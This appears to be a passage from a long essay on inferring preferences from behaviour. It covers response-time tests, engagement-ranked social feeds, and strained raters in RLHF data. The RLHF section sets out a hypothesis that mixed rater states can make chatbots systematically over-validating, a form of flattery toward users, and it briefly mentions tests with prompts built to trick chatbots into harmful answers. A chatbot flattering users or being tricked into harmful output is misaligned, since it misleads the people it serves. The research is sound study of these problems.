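Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that using the test has little downside even if the usual assumptions are right. If a symmetric model such as the Boltzmann rule produced the data, and the link between utility and speed holds, the test always recovers the correct preference. The same is true for a standard psychological model in which a person accumulates evidence until there is enough for one option. The test still works when the timing has extra noise, if that noise is independent of the utilities.

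Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024), in *Time is Knowledge*, later tried the method on data from an experiment by Clithero, in which 31 people chose between 17 snacks. They report that slightly more than 60 per cent of the choices revealed a preference by this test. Netzer co-wrote both papers.

A second theorem, this time assuming symmetric variation, predicts choices that nobody has observed. If someone usually chooses both peanuts and raisins over a biscuit, her preference between peanuts and raisins can be inferred from the time by which each has won half of all the choices in its pair. If she chose peanuts over the biscuit 80 times out of 100, the time for peanuts is that of the 50th fastest of those 80 choices. She prefers the snack with the shorter time. Using only choices between each snack and a common reference snack, this method correctly predicted about 80 per cent of people's choices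 between the other snacks. A conventional logit model, which uses the Boltzmann rule, correctly predicted 74 per cent.

Timing accounts for only part of the 80 per cent accuracy. In some pairs, one snack had usually been chosen over the reference and the other had usually been rejected in favour of it, so the choices alone made the order clear. Benkert and colleagues found that predictions based on timing alone were right about 65 per cent of the time. Their accuracy rose towards 100 per cent when the program kept only the pairs with the largest gaps in timing. This suggests that the link between utility and speed varies from one pair of snacks to another, so small gaps are unreliable.

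A craving for salt that lasted the whole session wouldn't show up in these figures, because it would affect both the choices used to make the predictions and the choices used to check them.

### When a craving passes the test

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues' model allows random variation of any shape, as long as it averages zero. A craving that always favours chocolate does not average zero, and neither did the bicycle seller's anger at insults.

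Suppose a worker values an apple one unit more than chocolate when she is calm, and a craving at five o'clock adds 3 units to the pull of chocolate. The average difference is then 2 units in favour of chocolate, and with Boltzmann noise she picks chocolate 88 per cent of the time. Because the noise is symmetric around this average, chocolate leads at every time limit and passes the test. The theorem is correct about the average of *D*, but it can't show that a craving added 3 units. A stronger craving would make her choose faster and look surer of what she wants.

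When a record mixes calm and craving choices, the test result depends on the proportion of each. For this worker, the test favours the apple if cravings affect fewer than about 24 per cent of her choices, favours chocolate if they affect more than about 38 per cent, and is inconclusive in between. Purchases from a vending machine that opens only in the late afternoon would be evidence that she prefers chocolate, while purchases from one that opens only after lunch would be evidence that she prefers the apple.

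Cravings could also break the link between utility and speed. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge that impulses may affect response times independently of the underlying utilities. If someone grabs chocolate before thinking about it, her speed doesn't reflect how much better the chocolate is, but the test will still count that speed as evidence that she prefers it.

If someone records when the worker is hungry, the program can run the test separately in each state, and the results will show that she prefers apples when calm and chocolate when hungry. As with the invariance test, the mismatch shows that something was omitted but not which result to use, and the timing doesn't favour either. If she is hungry when she chooses food to eat immediately, she is also hungry when she eats it, so her choice doesn't show whether the craving is distorting her judgement or accurately indicating how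 much she will enjoy the chocolate. Read and van Leeuwen could separate hunger at ordering from hunger at eating only because a week passed between the two.

Benkert and colleagues found a way to correct for some distortions when two of them are equally strong and push choices in opposite directions. They applied it to an experiment by Serra-Garcia and Szech, who asked about 600 people during the COVID-19 pandemic whether they would get vaccinated. One version had "yes" as the default answer, another had "no", and a third had no default. Someone who is truly indifferent should accept either default and take equally long with both. Benkert and colleagues used the response times under the two defaults to find how long such a person takes, and from that estimated how many people truly preferred not to be vaccinated.

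The share who declined was 34.2 per cent when "no" was the default and 30.3 per cent when "yes" was. The method estimated the undistorted share at 33.8 per cent, close to the 33.5 per cent who declined when there was no default. Averaging the two would have given 32.3 per cent. Benkert and colleagues repeated this on 5,000 resampled versions of the data, and in 55 per cent of them their method came closest of the three they compared.

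A program could treat hunger and fullness as two opposite defaults, but they may not be equally strong. Suppose half of a workforce truly prefers apples to chocolate, and tastes follow the same distribution as the noise in the Boltzmann rule. If hunger adds 3 units to the appeal of chocolate and fullness adds only 1 to the appeal of apples, the estimated share who prefer apples will be 27 per cent. Serra-Garcia and Szech could check the vaccine estimate by asking the question without a default, but a worker always has some level of appetite when she picks a snack, so someone has to decide how hungry she should be for her choice to count.

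## Feeds that learn from clicks on angry posts

A social media post can make someone angry enough to reply, and the software that ranks her feed will count the reply as a sign that she wants more such posts. The worker in the canteen was hungry before she saw the chocolate, but on a feed the options can produce the feeling, and what people do in that state affects which options they get next.

### From a reply to a preference

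Many platforms rank posts mainly by predicted engagement, such as the chance that a user will reply, share or keep watching. In April 2023 Twitter's software predicted ten types of engagement with each tweet, including replying to it and lingering on it for at least two minutes, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues explain in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). They describe ranking by engagement as optimising for revealed preferences, the preferences implied by people's behaviour, as opposed to stated preferences, which are what people say they want.

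Suppose a nurse replies to 10 per cent of the posts that insult her political party and to 2 per cent of her friends' holiday photos. The log-odds of a reply are −2.2 for an insult and −3.9 for a photo. If the software treats replying and scrolling past as two options under the Boltzmann rule, with β at 1, it will infer that an insult is worth 1.7 units more to her than a photo. But if anger adds 3 units to her urge to reply to insults, an insult is worth 1.3 units less to her than a photo. The software fills her feed with insults, and she replies to about a tenth of them, as it predicted.

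### Auditing Twitter's feed

In February 2023 Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users. Each installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets from their ranked feed and covered the screen so the participant couldn't read them yet. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then read both sets, mixed in random order. For each tweet, they rated the emotions its author expressed and the emotions they felt themselves, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

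The chronological feed is a useful comparison because users choose whom to follow. If they simply liked following angry people, both feeds would contain many angry posts. The table shows the difference between the ranked and chronological feeds in standard deviations.

| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
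| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The tweets in the ranked feed were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, each by 0.24 standard deviations. They left readers feeling worse about their opponents (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08).

Milli and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance, predicting that the ranked feed would make people happier and less angry because platforms tend to keep the rankings that bring users back. Readers did report slightly more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. The language model GPT-4's ratings of the tweets' content showed a similar pattern. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023), a separate study, also found that the ranking amplified emotionally charged and toxic tweets.

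Ranking may influence even a chronological feed by changing whom people follow. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned users to a ranked or a chronological feed after Twitter had become X. The ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after switching the ranking off. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison doesn't account for such effects, so it may understate ranking's long-term effects.

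### Why people might click on what they don't want

If engagement were value plus random error, people would, on average, most want to see the posts they engage with most. In Twitter's own experiments, people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed than with the chronological one. Yet they wanted the political tweets in the ranked feed less than those in the chronological feed. Some factor must have raised the predicted engagement of these tweets without making people want them, and a utility inferred from engagement alone would omit that factor.

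Anger is an obvious candidate because the ranking amplified it far more than any other emotion in political tweets. But Milli and colleagues compared the contents of the two feeds and didn't record which tweets each participant clicked on, so their audit can't show that anger caused the clicks. Curiosity about what the other side is saying or a habit of opening every notification could also produce the gap. The nurse might reply to an insult because she thinks somebody should answer it, while wishing nobody had posted it. Her reply would express something she values, but the software would still be wrong to send her more insults.

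People may also give answers that make them look good. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, tried to reduce this problem by asking 20 social media users aged 18 to 24 to arrange a feed for an invented person. The participants said they wanted high-quality information but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. The feeds they arranged used more reliable sources than a feed designed to maximise engagement, and participants found the arranged feeds more satisfying. People may still choose worthier reading for somebody else than for themselves. The study also can't show how common the gap between stated preferences and engagement is, because Kim and colleagues excluded the four people who didn't have one.

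Stated preferences are not free of feeling either. Milli and colleagues asked people how angry a tweet had made them, and then whether they wanted to see more tweets like it. Someone who was still angry might have said no to a tweet that, by the next morning, she would have been glad to have read. The gap between the two measures therefore shows that at least one of them reflects something other than a stable wish to see the post, but it doesn't show how much of the error comes from each.

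### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues used the same answers to simulate a different feed. They scored each of a person's roughly twenty tweets as 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, then kept the ten highest-scoring ones, breaking ties at random. These tweets expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness than the ones Twitter's ranking chose, and readers' own emotions differed in the same way. The tweets were also less partisan and less hostile.

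Hostility dropped because the new feed contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Ranking by stated preference could therefore fill more of people's feeds with views they already hold. Participants' willingness to keep attacks on the other side is also weak evidence that they were not answering to look good, although partisans may not find such attacks embarrassing.

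Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced hostility without showing people more of their own side. But that rule came from the researchers, not from anything the users had said they wanted. The test also drew on only about twenty tweets per person, around half of them picked by the engagement ranking. A platform with millions of posts available might find civil ones by opponents that people would be happy to read.

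Survey answers are much rarer than clicks. Milli and colleagues report that many platforms already train models to predict survey answers from the few they collect, but that engagement still dominates the ranking.

### An impulsive self and a deliberate one

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) works out what a platform that cared only about its users' welfare could learn from engagement. The paper compares the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl away.

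In their model, two selves share the scrolling. After each post, there is a probability *p* that it appealed to the impulsive self, in which case the user moves on to the next post without considering whether to stop. Otherwise the deliberate self decides. It remains interested after each post with probability *q*, and while it is interested a post is worth *v* on average. Every post also costs *W*, the value of whatever else she could have been doing. Once the deliberate self has lost interest, further posts are worth nothing to her, but she can't leave until a post fails to hook the impulsive self. On average, a session then has

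$$\text{length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

$$\text{net value} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

In each formula, the first term covers the posts she wanted and the second covers the ones she saw after she'd had enough. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the "moreishness" of the content. The model doesn't include what makes a post moreish, so the cause could be anger or curiosity.

Suppose *v* is 4 and *W* is 1, and the platform tries out two changes to the feed.

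| Feed | *q* | *p* | Average posts per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 5 |
| Holds her interest for longer | 0.75 | 0.5 | 5 | 11 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 3 |

Both changes lengthen the average session from three posts to five, but the first more than doubles what she gets out of it, while the second makes her worse off. Swapping *p* and *q* doesn't change the probability of any session length, so a platform can't tell the two new feeds apart by session length, however many sessions it records. If it takes longer sessions as a sign of happier users, it would rate the two feeds equally.

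Moreishness isn't always bad for her. If each of the more moreish posts were also worth one unit more, that feed would be as good for her as the original.

Whether she opens the app is more informative, because in this model the deliberate self makes that decision before any post can hook her. If the platform keeps raising *p* in the last feed, her sessions lengthen to an average of eight posts, where the net value reaches zero. If *p* rises any further, she quits. A platform could therefore watch for changes that lengthen sessions but reduce the number of people who visit. This signal depends on users correctly predicting what a visit will be like, and people often mispredict their feelings. It also depends on users making a deliberate decision rather than opening the app out of habit.

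Unlike session lengths, surveys can distinguish the two feeds. After a ten-post session, the user whose interest lasts has gained 22.7 units on average, and the user of the moreish feed only 1.3. On the moreish feed, satisfaction is highest after four-post sessions and declines as sessions get longer. Even a small survey might reveal this pattern, which could help the platform decide how far to trust its much larger record of engagement.

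A platform could also suggest a break, which gives people who were only hooked a chance to leave, while those who are still interested will carry on. If autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip far more than of science lessons, the gossip is probably more moreish. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that these inferences depend on the designer's beliefs about how a break or autoplay affects people, which can't be derived from the data alone.

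Like the temptation formula for snacks, the model takes a side, because it treats the deliberate self's preferences as the person's actual ones.

### Experiments on live feeds

If anger drives engagement, removing the posts that cause it should reduce engagement. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested this on X with 1,256 people in the summer of 2024, in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025). For a week, a browser extension moved posts hostile to political opponents or democratic norms down some people's feeds and added more such posts to other people's. Participants reported how they felt in short surveys within the feed.

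People who saw fewer hostile posts rated their anger 5.1 points lower on a 100-point scale than a control group, and those who saw more rated it 5.1 points higher. Engagement didn't change significantly. The reshare rate fell from 0.74 to 0.46 per cent with fewer hostile posts and rose from 0.52 to 1.07 per cent with more. These changes fit the idea that anger drives sharing, but they could be due to chance. Hostile political posts also got no more engagement than moderate political ones. So the evidence that ranked feeds contain more anger is stronger than the evidence that anger makes people click.

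The result is also a problem for a program that learns from behaviour, because the two groups felt measurably different while they scrolled, but their likes and reshares barely reflected the difference.

An experiment on Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders build their own rankings, had a similar result. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes how a team led by William Brady assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 American election. One feed was chronological, one ranked posts by engagement, and one played down toxic posts and people who post constantly. The engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37 per cent before the election and nearly 80 per cent after it, compared with the chronological feed. It didn't significantly change how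 much people posted, liked or shared. After the election, users of the third feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did. Bluesky's users lean left, so people elsewhere may react differently.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, which tested five alternative rankings over six months on 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit and X on desktop computers. Taken together, the new rankings slightly reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties, but people reported slightly worse experiences (by 0.038 standard deviations). They spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X.

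Most of that decline came from two of the five rankings, one that added news from reliable sources and one that added posts contradicting political stereotypes. Stray and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that bad news is upsetting and that the new posts may have displaced ones people valued. A ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones reduced hostility without a significant decline in people's experience. A designer who measured only how pleasant a feed felt might reject the added news, even though people often say they want reliable information.

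Asking people about the whole feed, instead of one post at a time, may capture more of what they want. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants preferred a feed built from an interview about their wishes 48 per cent of the time and a baseline feed 29 per cent of the time. When they specified their wishes through a structured manual process, they preferred the resulting feed 33 per cent of the time and the baseline 28 per cent, a difference too small to show a preference for either.

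## Ratings that train language models, given under strain

People scrolling through a feed choose posts for themselves. Chatbot developers can avoid relying on engagement by paying people to compare answers written for somebody else. A paid rater has little to gain from either answer, but she may be exhausted or upset by what she has just read, and the record of her choice won't include that.

### From a rater's choice to a chatbot's answer

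In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers start with a language model that they have already trained on example answers. They use raters' comparisons of its answers to fit a reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula. The developers then train the language model to produce answers with higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. If this training works perfectly, the probability of answer *y* to prompt *x* becomes

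$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}}{Z(x)}$$

Here π<sub>0</sub> is the probability before this stage, *r* is the score, λ is the strength of the penalty, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. When λ is small, a slight advantage in score can make one answer far more common than another.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out that the available records usually contain the prompt, the two answers and the rater's choice, and often the time. The records rarely include how long the rater had been working, what she had read earlier or how she felt.

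### Averaging calm and strained choices

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk let the score of an answer depend on the rater's state, *s*:

$$P_s(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y\mid s)-r(x,y'\mid s))}}$$

The reward model doesn't receive *s*. It learns from the average of these probabilities over all the states in which raters happened to work.

Suppose a user writes that her father has died and she can't face going to work. One answer offers only comfort, while another offers a sentence of comfort and then explains how to ask for leave. A calm rater values the comfort-only answer 0.5 units less than the practical one. After a morning of reading about abuse, the same rater values it 2 units more than the practical one.

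| Rater's state | Reward difference (comforting minus practical) | Chance of choosing the comforting answer |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | −0.5 | 38% |
| Strained | +2 | 88% |
| Half of each | +0.53 (fitted) | 63% |

The reward model ranks the comforting answer higher, although calm raters rank it lower. As with the angry bicycle seller, collecting more data under the same conditions wouldn't correct this. With these numbers, the ranking reverses once strained choices make up more than 24 per cent of the record.

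The last stage of training magnifies the difference. Suppose the language model originally gave only these two answers, equally often. With λ at 0.5, it would give the comforting answer 27 per cent of the time if all the raters had been calm, and 74 per cent after the mixed ratings. With λ at 0.1, the figures are below 1 per cent and above 99 per cent.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use milder numbers in their own illustration. A fifth of the ratings come from strained raters, and strain raises the chance of choosing one kind of answer by 15 percentage points, so the average chance across all ratings rises by 3 points. If calm raters were evenly split, the reward model would fit a reward difference of 0.12, which is tiny for a single pair. But if the shift recurs across a whole class of prompts, the favoured kind of answer gains a consistent advantage. With λ at 0.1, an even split between the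 two kinds of answer would become 77 to 23.

### Why agreement doesn't reveal a shared shift

Developers often check ratings by looking at whether raters agree. In the example, two calm raters would agree 53 per cent of the time and two strained raters 79 per cent, because strain pushes both towards the same answer. If a developer gave each comparison to two raters in the same state and discarded disagreements, it would remove more calm choices than strained ones, and the comforting answer's share of the ratings would rise from 63 to 70 per cent.

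Testing the reward model on held-out ratings from the same workforce doesn't help. These ratings contain the same shift, so a reward model that has learned the shift will score better than one that hasn't.

The shift doesn't depend on raters becoming strained at the same time. It would survive averaging even if their states were independent, as long as strain usually favoured the same kind of answer. Shared conditions cause a further problem by making the average less precise than it looks. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard formula from survey research, in which the number of ratings is divided by

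$$1 + (n-1)\rho$$

where *n* is the number of raters in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With groups of 200 and a ρ of 0.1, 1,000 raters who each give one rating provide only as much information as 48 independent ones. For an even split, the 95 per cent margin of error is then about 14 percentage points instead of 3. Nobody has directly measured this correlation among RLHF raters.

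### An audit for strain

Most public evidence of psychological strain in this kind of work concerns content moderators and people who label harmful material. There is much less about people who compare chatbot answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that strain could still affect the comparisons, because the same workers may do both kinds of task or because the prompts themselves may describe violence, abuse or self-harm.

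They propose that strained raters prefer answers that acknowledge feelings at once, validate them without conditions, mirror the user's emotions and put off practical advice. They call this pattern "survival level emotional authenticity" and make five predictions:

1. Raters' preference for unconditional validation grows with their exposure to distressing material.
2. In chatbots' answers, the pattern is strongest on prompts about trauma or loneliness and weakest on factual questions.
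3. Chatbots trained by different groups of raters under different conditions differ most on distressing prompts.
4. On those prompts, affected chatbots offer much more validation relative to advice or referrals.
5. When a prompt is on the border between needing support and calling for a refusal, such as one that expresses suicidal thoughts, affected chatbots lean towards support.

The proposed audit applies to any chatbot that follows instructions. It uses 200 prompts, 50 each about trauma, loneliness, neutral facts and borderline safety cases, and collects at least five answers to each. Software measures features such as how early validation appears, how many hedges an answer contains, and how many sentences validate the user's feelings compared with how many redirect the user. A developer who simply wanted a warmer chatbot might make it warmer on every subject, so Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk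 look for warmth that rises mainly on distressing prompts.

That comparison can't establish the cause, because a developer might deliberately make a chatbot warmer towards people in distress, or the chatbot might be following instructions to be warmer. Only the first prediction is about the raters themselves, and testing it requires records that companies keep private.

The paper offers a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but reports no measured effect of strain on ratings or on any chatbot. Its definition of a rater's state also includes attention and self-regulation, so even a confirmed effect might come from fatigue rather than affect.

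The proposed pilot study would compare three versions of Tulu 3, an openly available language model, from successive stages of training. It would test whether the measurements are reliable, but couldn't show whether strain had affected anyone's ratings. Another language model, GPT-4o, supplied preference ratings for part of Tulu 3's training. If GPT-4o had learned the pattern from human raters, its ratings could pass the pattern on to Tulu 3 without any strained person taking part.

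A controlled experiment would provide better evidence. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest comparing ratings given under neutral conditions with ratings given under induced stress, subject to ethical review. Randomly assigning raters to the two conditions would make this an invariance test like the ones with the ultimatum game.

As before, the test couldn't show which ratings to use. Calm raters may give better advice about asking for leave, but strained raters may better understand what a grieving person can bear to read.

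### Raters who contradict themselves

Researchers can look for unstable judgements without measuring raters' state. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose four checks of whether a rater answers consistently: when she sees the same item again, when its wording changes but its meaning doesn't, when the order of the options changes, and when different items concern the same value. Their experiments focus on the first two checks, using existing datasets in which people gave scores instead of choosing between two answers.

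Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in the first dataset, PRISM, in which someone gave an identical exchange with the same chatbot scores at least 15 points apart on separate occasions. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as "non-attitudes", where the rater had no real opinion to report, and another 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. For example, someone gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye was a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. These figures describe only the contradictions, so they don't mean that most ratings in the dataset are meaningless.

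In the second dataset, PluriHarms, raters scored how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues compared the scores each rater gave to prompts with equivalent meanings and found that 16.7 per cent of the pairs of scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version of the request.

Inconsistent raters also tended to judge prompts less harmful. According to the paper's results section, the less consistent half of the raters gave ratings that averaged 13.19 points lower than those of the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts. The abstract says that this filtering also shifted average ratings by over 13 points, but if both halves gave equally many ratings, removing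 the less consistent half would raise the average by only 6.6 points.

Part of the gap may come from the rating scale. Someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to contradict herself, so she will look consistent even if she hasn't thought about the prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting raters would produce a better reward model.

None of this proves that feelings caused the contradictions. A rater may have changed her mind, misread a prompt or forgotten how she had used the scale before. Ghafouri and colleagues report that contradictions persisted among raters who passed attention checks, so carelessness is less likely to explain all of them.

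Strain can also distort ratings without making them inconsistent. If the rater in the bereavement example is strained every day, she will choose the comforting answer 88 per cent of the time in every session. A colleague who is strained only on Tuesdays will contradict herself more often. A filter that removes inconsistent raters is therefore more likely to remove the colleague, even though she is calm for more of her ratings.

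### Estimating a spread of scores

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat a rater's state as one case of hidden context, their term for anything that affects ratings but that the reward model doesn't receive. A rater's identity, her income and the instructions she followed can also be hidden context.

If every pair of answers is compared equally often, an ordinary reward model provably ranks answers by their average chance of beating the others, which is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. The ranking reflects how often raters prefer an answer but not how much it matters to them.

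One example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Suppose that mentioning the grants lowers utility by one unit for 80 per cent of users and raises it by 20 units for the other 20 per cent. Average utility rises by 3.2 units, but four-fifths of the comparisons favour answers that omit the grants, so the reward model learns to score those answers higher.

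Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover even the correct order of average utilities from comparisons with hidden context, however many comparisons it has. The order comes out right under certain conditions, such as when the hidden context adds bell-shaped noise that is independent for each answer and has the same distribution for every answer. A passing mood that is as likely to favour one answer as another could meet that condition, but strain that makes raters favour comforting answers would not.

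Their method, distributional preference learning, estimates a spread of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. In one version, the scores of an answer follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, so that

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}\right)$$

where Φ converts the result into a probability. An answer with a large σ is one that raters probably judge differently depending on something the record omits. To measure the problem across a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate

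$$r^2 = \frac{\text{variance of } \mu}{\text{variance of } \mu + \text{average of } \sigma^2}$$

A value near 1 means the text of the answers accounts for nearly all the variation in scores, and a lower value suggests more hidden context.

They tested this on a public dataset in which raters had judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The *r*<sup>2</sup> was 0.89 for the helpfulness ratings and 0.77 for the harmlessness ratings, but only 0.53 when they combined the two without giving the model the criterion used for each rating. A version of the method that didn't assume a bell curve gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions detected the missing information, but the helpfulness ratings scored 0.89 with one and 0.63 with the other, so a single value is a poor measure of how much context is missing.

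The spread of scores can also make a system more cautious. Siththaranjan and colleagues ranked answers by the score near the bottom of each spread (the 1st percentile) instead of by the average, and tested this on prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above a safe one 25.1 per cent of the time, compared with 13.4 per cent for the cautious version that didn't assume a bell curve. The cautious version was slightly less accurate at judging helpfulness on ordinary prompts, at 66.2 per cent compared with the ordinary model's 68.2.

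Caution doesn't reliably correct for strain, because comparisons reveal only differences between scores. In the bereavement example, suppose the practical answer always scores 0, while the comforting one scores −0.5 with calm raters and +2 with strained ones. A cautious system picks the practical answer, as calm raters would, because its worst score is higher. But the comparisons would be the same if the comforting answer always scored 0 and the practical one scored +0.5 with calm raters and −2 with strained ones, and then the system would pick the comforting answer. Comparing both with other answers could show which one's score varies more relative to the rest, but not whether calm or strained ratings deserve more trust.

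If everyone is equally strained all the time, the method may not detect anything unusual. An 88 per cent preference for the comforting answer fits a constant difference in scores just as well as it fits a shift caused by strain. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend that developers inspect answers whose scores have a wide spread. This might lead developers to suspect strain, but they can't determine the cause from the spread.

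*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* describes a method that infers a hidden variable for each user and adapts the reward model to it, instead of averaging over all users. The method suits lasting differences between people, but a rater whose preferences change between morning and afternoon would need more than one value of that variable.

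### The "regret" model is not about feeling regret

One alternative to the usual model of ratings has a name that suggests it includes an emotion. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, define regret as the amount by which someone's decisions fall short of the best available ones. For a single action *a* in situation *s*, it is

$$\text{regret}(s,a) = V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a)$$

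where *V*\* is the total reward a person can expect if she always acts optimally, and *Q*\* is what she can expect if she takes action *a* first and acts optimally afterwards.

The student from the earlier example can win £10 or lose £6 on a coin toss. If her reward is money, her regret is £2 for refusing, even if she never thinks about the bet again, and zero for accepting, even if she loses and feels terrible.

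Knox and colleagues propose that people comparing two short clips of behaviour prefer the one with less regret. The usual assumption is that they prefer the one that collects more reward during the clip. These models can make different predictions. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, so it has lost no reward. In the other, a car escapes a serious crash with a scrape and loses a little reward. The reward model predicts that people will prefer the first clip, but the regret model predicts that they will prefer the second.

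To compare the models, Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game and collected 1,812 preferences from 50 of them. The regret model had an average prediction error of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the usual model and 0.69 for guessing. The geometric mean of the probability it gave to people's actual choices was about 57 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for the usual model. Rewards learned using the regret model also produced near-optimal driving more often when the set of preferences was small, though both models led to near-optimal driving when the set was large.

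If people judge by regret but a developer assumes they judge by reward, the resulting "reward" function measures how good each action is compared with the best alternative. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) find that this mistake does little harm if the developer avoids one pitfall, and suggest that it may be happening in chatbot training. The regret and reward models make the same predictions about complete answers to one prompt if the conversation ends there, but they can differ when an answer affects the rest of the conversation.

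Neither model includes the rater's state. If strained raters choose the comforting answer, the regret model will conclude that it was the better decision.

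## Why behaviour alone cannot separate feelings from values

At a family dinner, a man mocks his sister for losing her job. She responds by telling everyone that he is bankrupt, a secret she has kept for a year. Suppose a program that drafts her messages has to work out what she values before their next quarrel. If she wants to hurt people who humiliate her, the program should help her write a cruel reply. If she wants peace in the family but lost her temper, it should hold the reply until morning.

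*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that even a complete record of her behaviour can't establish which of these is right. The proof isn't specific to anger. A reward function affects behaviour only through a planner, and the program observes neither.

### Three explanations of one outburst

Armstrong and Mindermann treat a planner as a function *p* that takes a reward function *R* and returns a policy π. A planner and a reward are compatible with a person's behaviour if

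$$p(R) = \pi$$

Suppose the sister faces only two situations, a calm evening and an evening when her brother mocks her. In each, she can keep his secret or reveal it. She keeps it when calm and reveals it when he mocks her, and at least three explanations fit these choices.

| Explanation | Reward when calm | Reward when he mocks her | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vengeful | Keep +1, reveal −1 | Keep −1, reveal +1 | Picks the highest reward |
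| Peaceful, but overcome by anger | Keep +1, reveal −1 | Keep +1, reveal −1 | Picks the highest reward when calm, reveals the secret when he mocks her |
| Anti-rational | Keep −1, reveal +1 | Keep +1, reveal −1 | Picks the lowest reward |

The anti-rational woman longs to expose her brother on calm evenings and to protect him when he mocks her, and she does the opposite of what she wants every time. Nobody is like this, but she behaves exactly like the other two. Her explanation is the vengeful one with both parts reversed. If −*p* is the planner that treats every reward as *p* would treat its negative, the two reversals cancel out:

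$$(-p)(-R) = p(R)$$

Any reward is compatible with what she does. A planner that ignores the reward and always returns "keep the secret when calm, reveal it when he mocks me" would produce the same behaviour even if she cared about nothing.

If the program starts by treating all planners and rewards as equally likely, the behaviour it sees does not help it identify the reward. Considering only which action a reward favours in each situation, there are four possible rewards and four possible policies. A planner assigns a policy to each reward, so there are 4<sup>4</sup> = 256 planners. For each reward, exactly 64 planners produce the behaviour the program saw, so each reward still has a probability of one in four.

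### Why more situations don't help

Suppose the program's data also include the sister driving her brother to hospital a week later. With three situations there are eight possible rewards, and each fits her choices when paired with any of 2,097,152 planners, so all eight still fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the program already has her choice for every situation, including ones that never arise. It can then predict her perfectly, and watching her longer would add no information.

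Observing more situations does help a program that considers only some planners. In the doughnut example, a walk after a large lunch could distinguish hunger from temptation because the programmers had assumed that lunch removes one and not the other. Similarly, a programmer might specify that the sister's anger lasts ten minutes. If she then exposed her brother an hour after the insult, the program could infer that she meant to, but only because the programmer had supplied the ten-minute limit.

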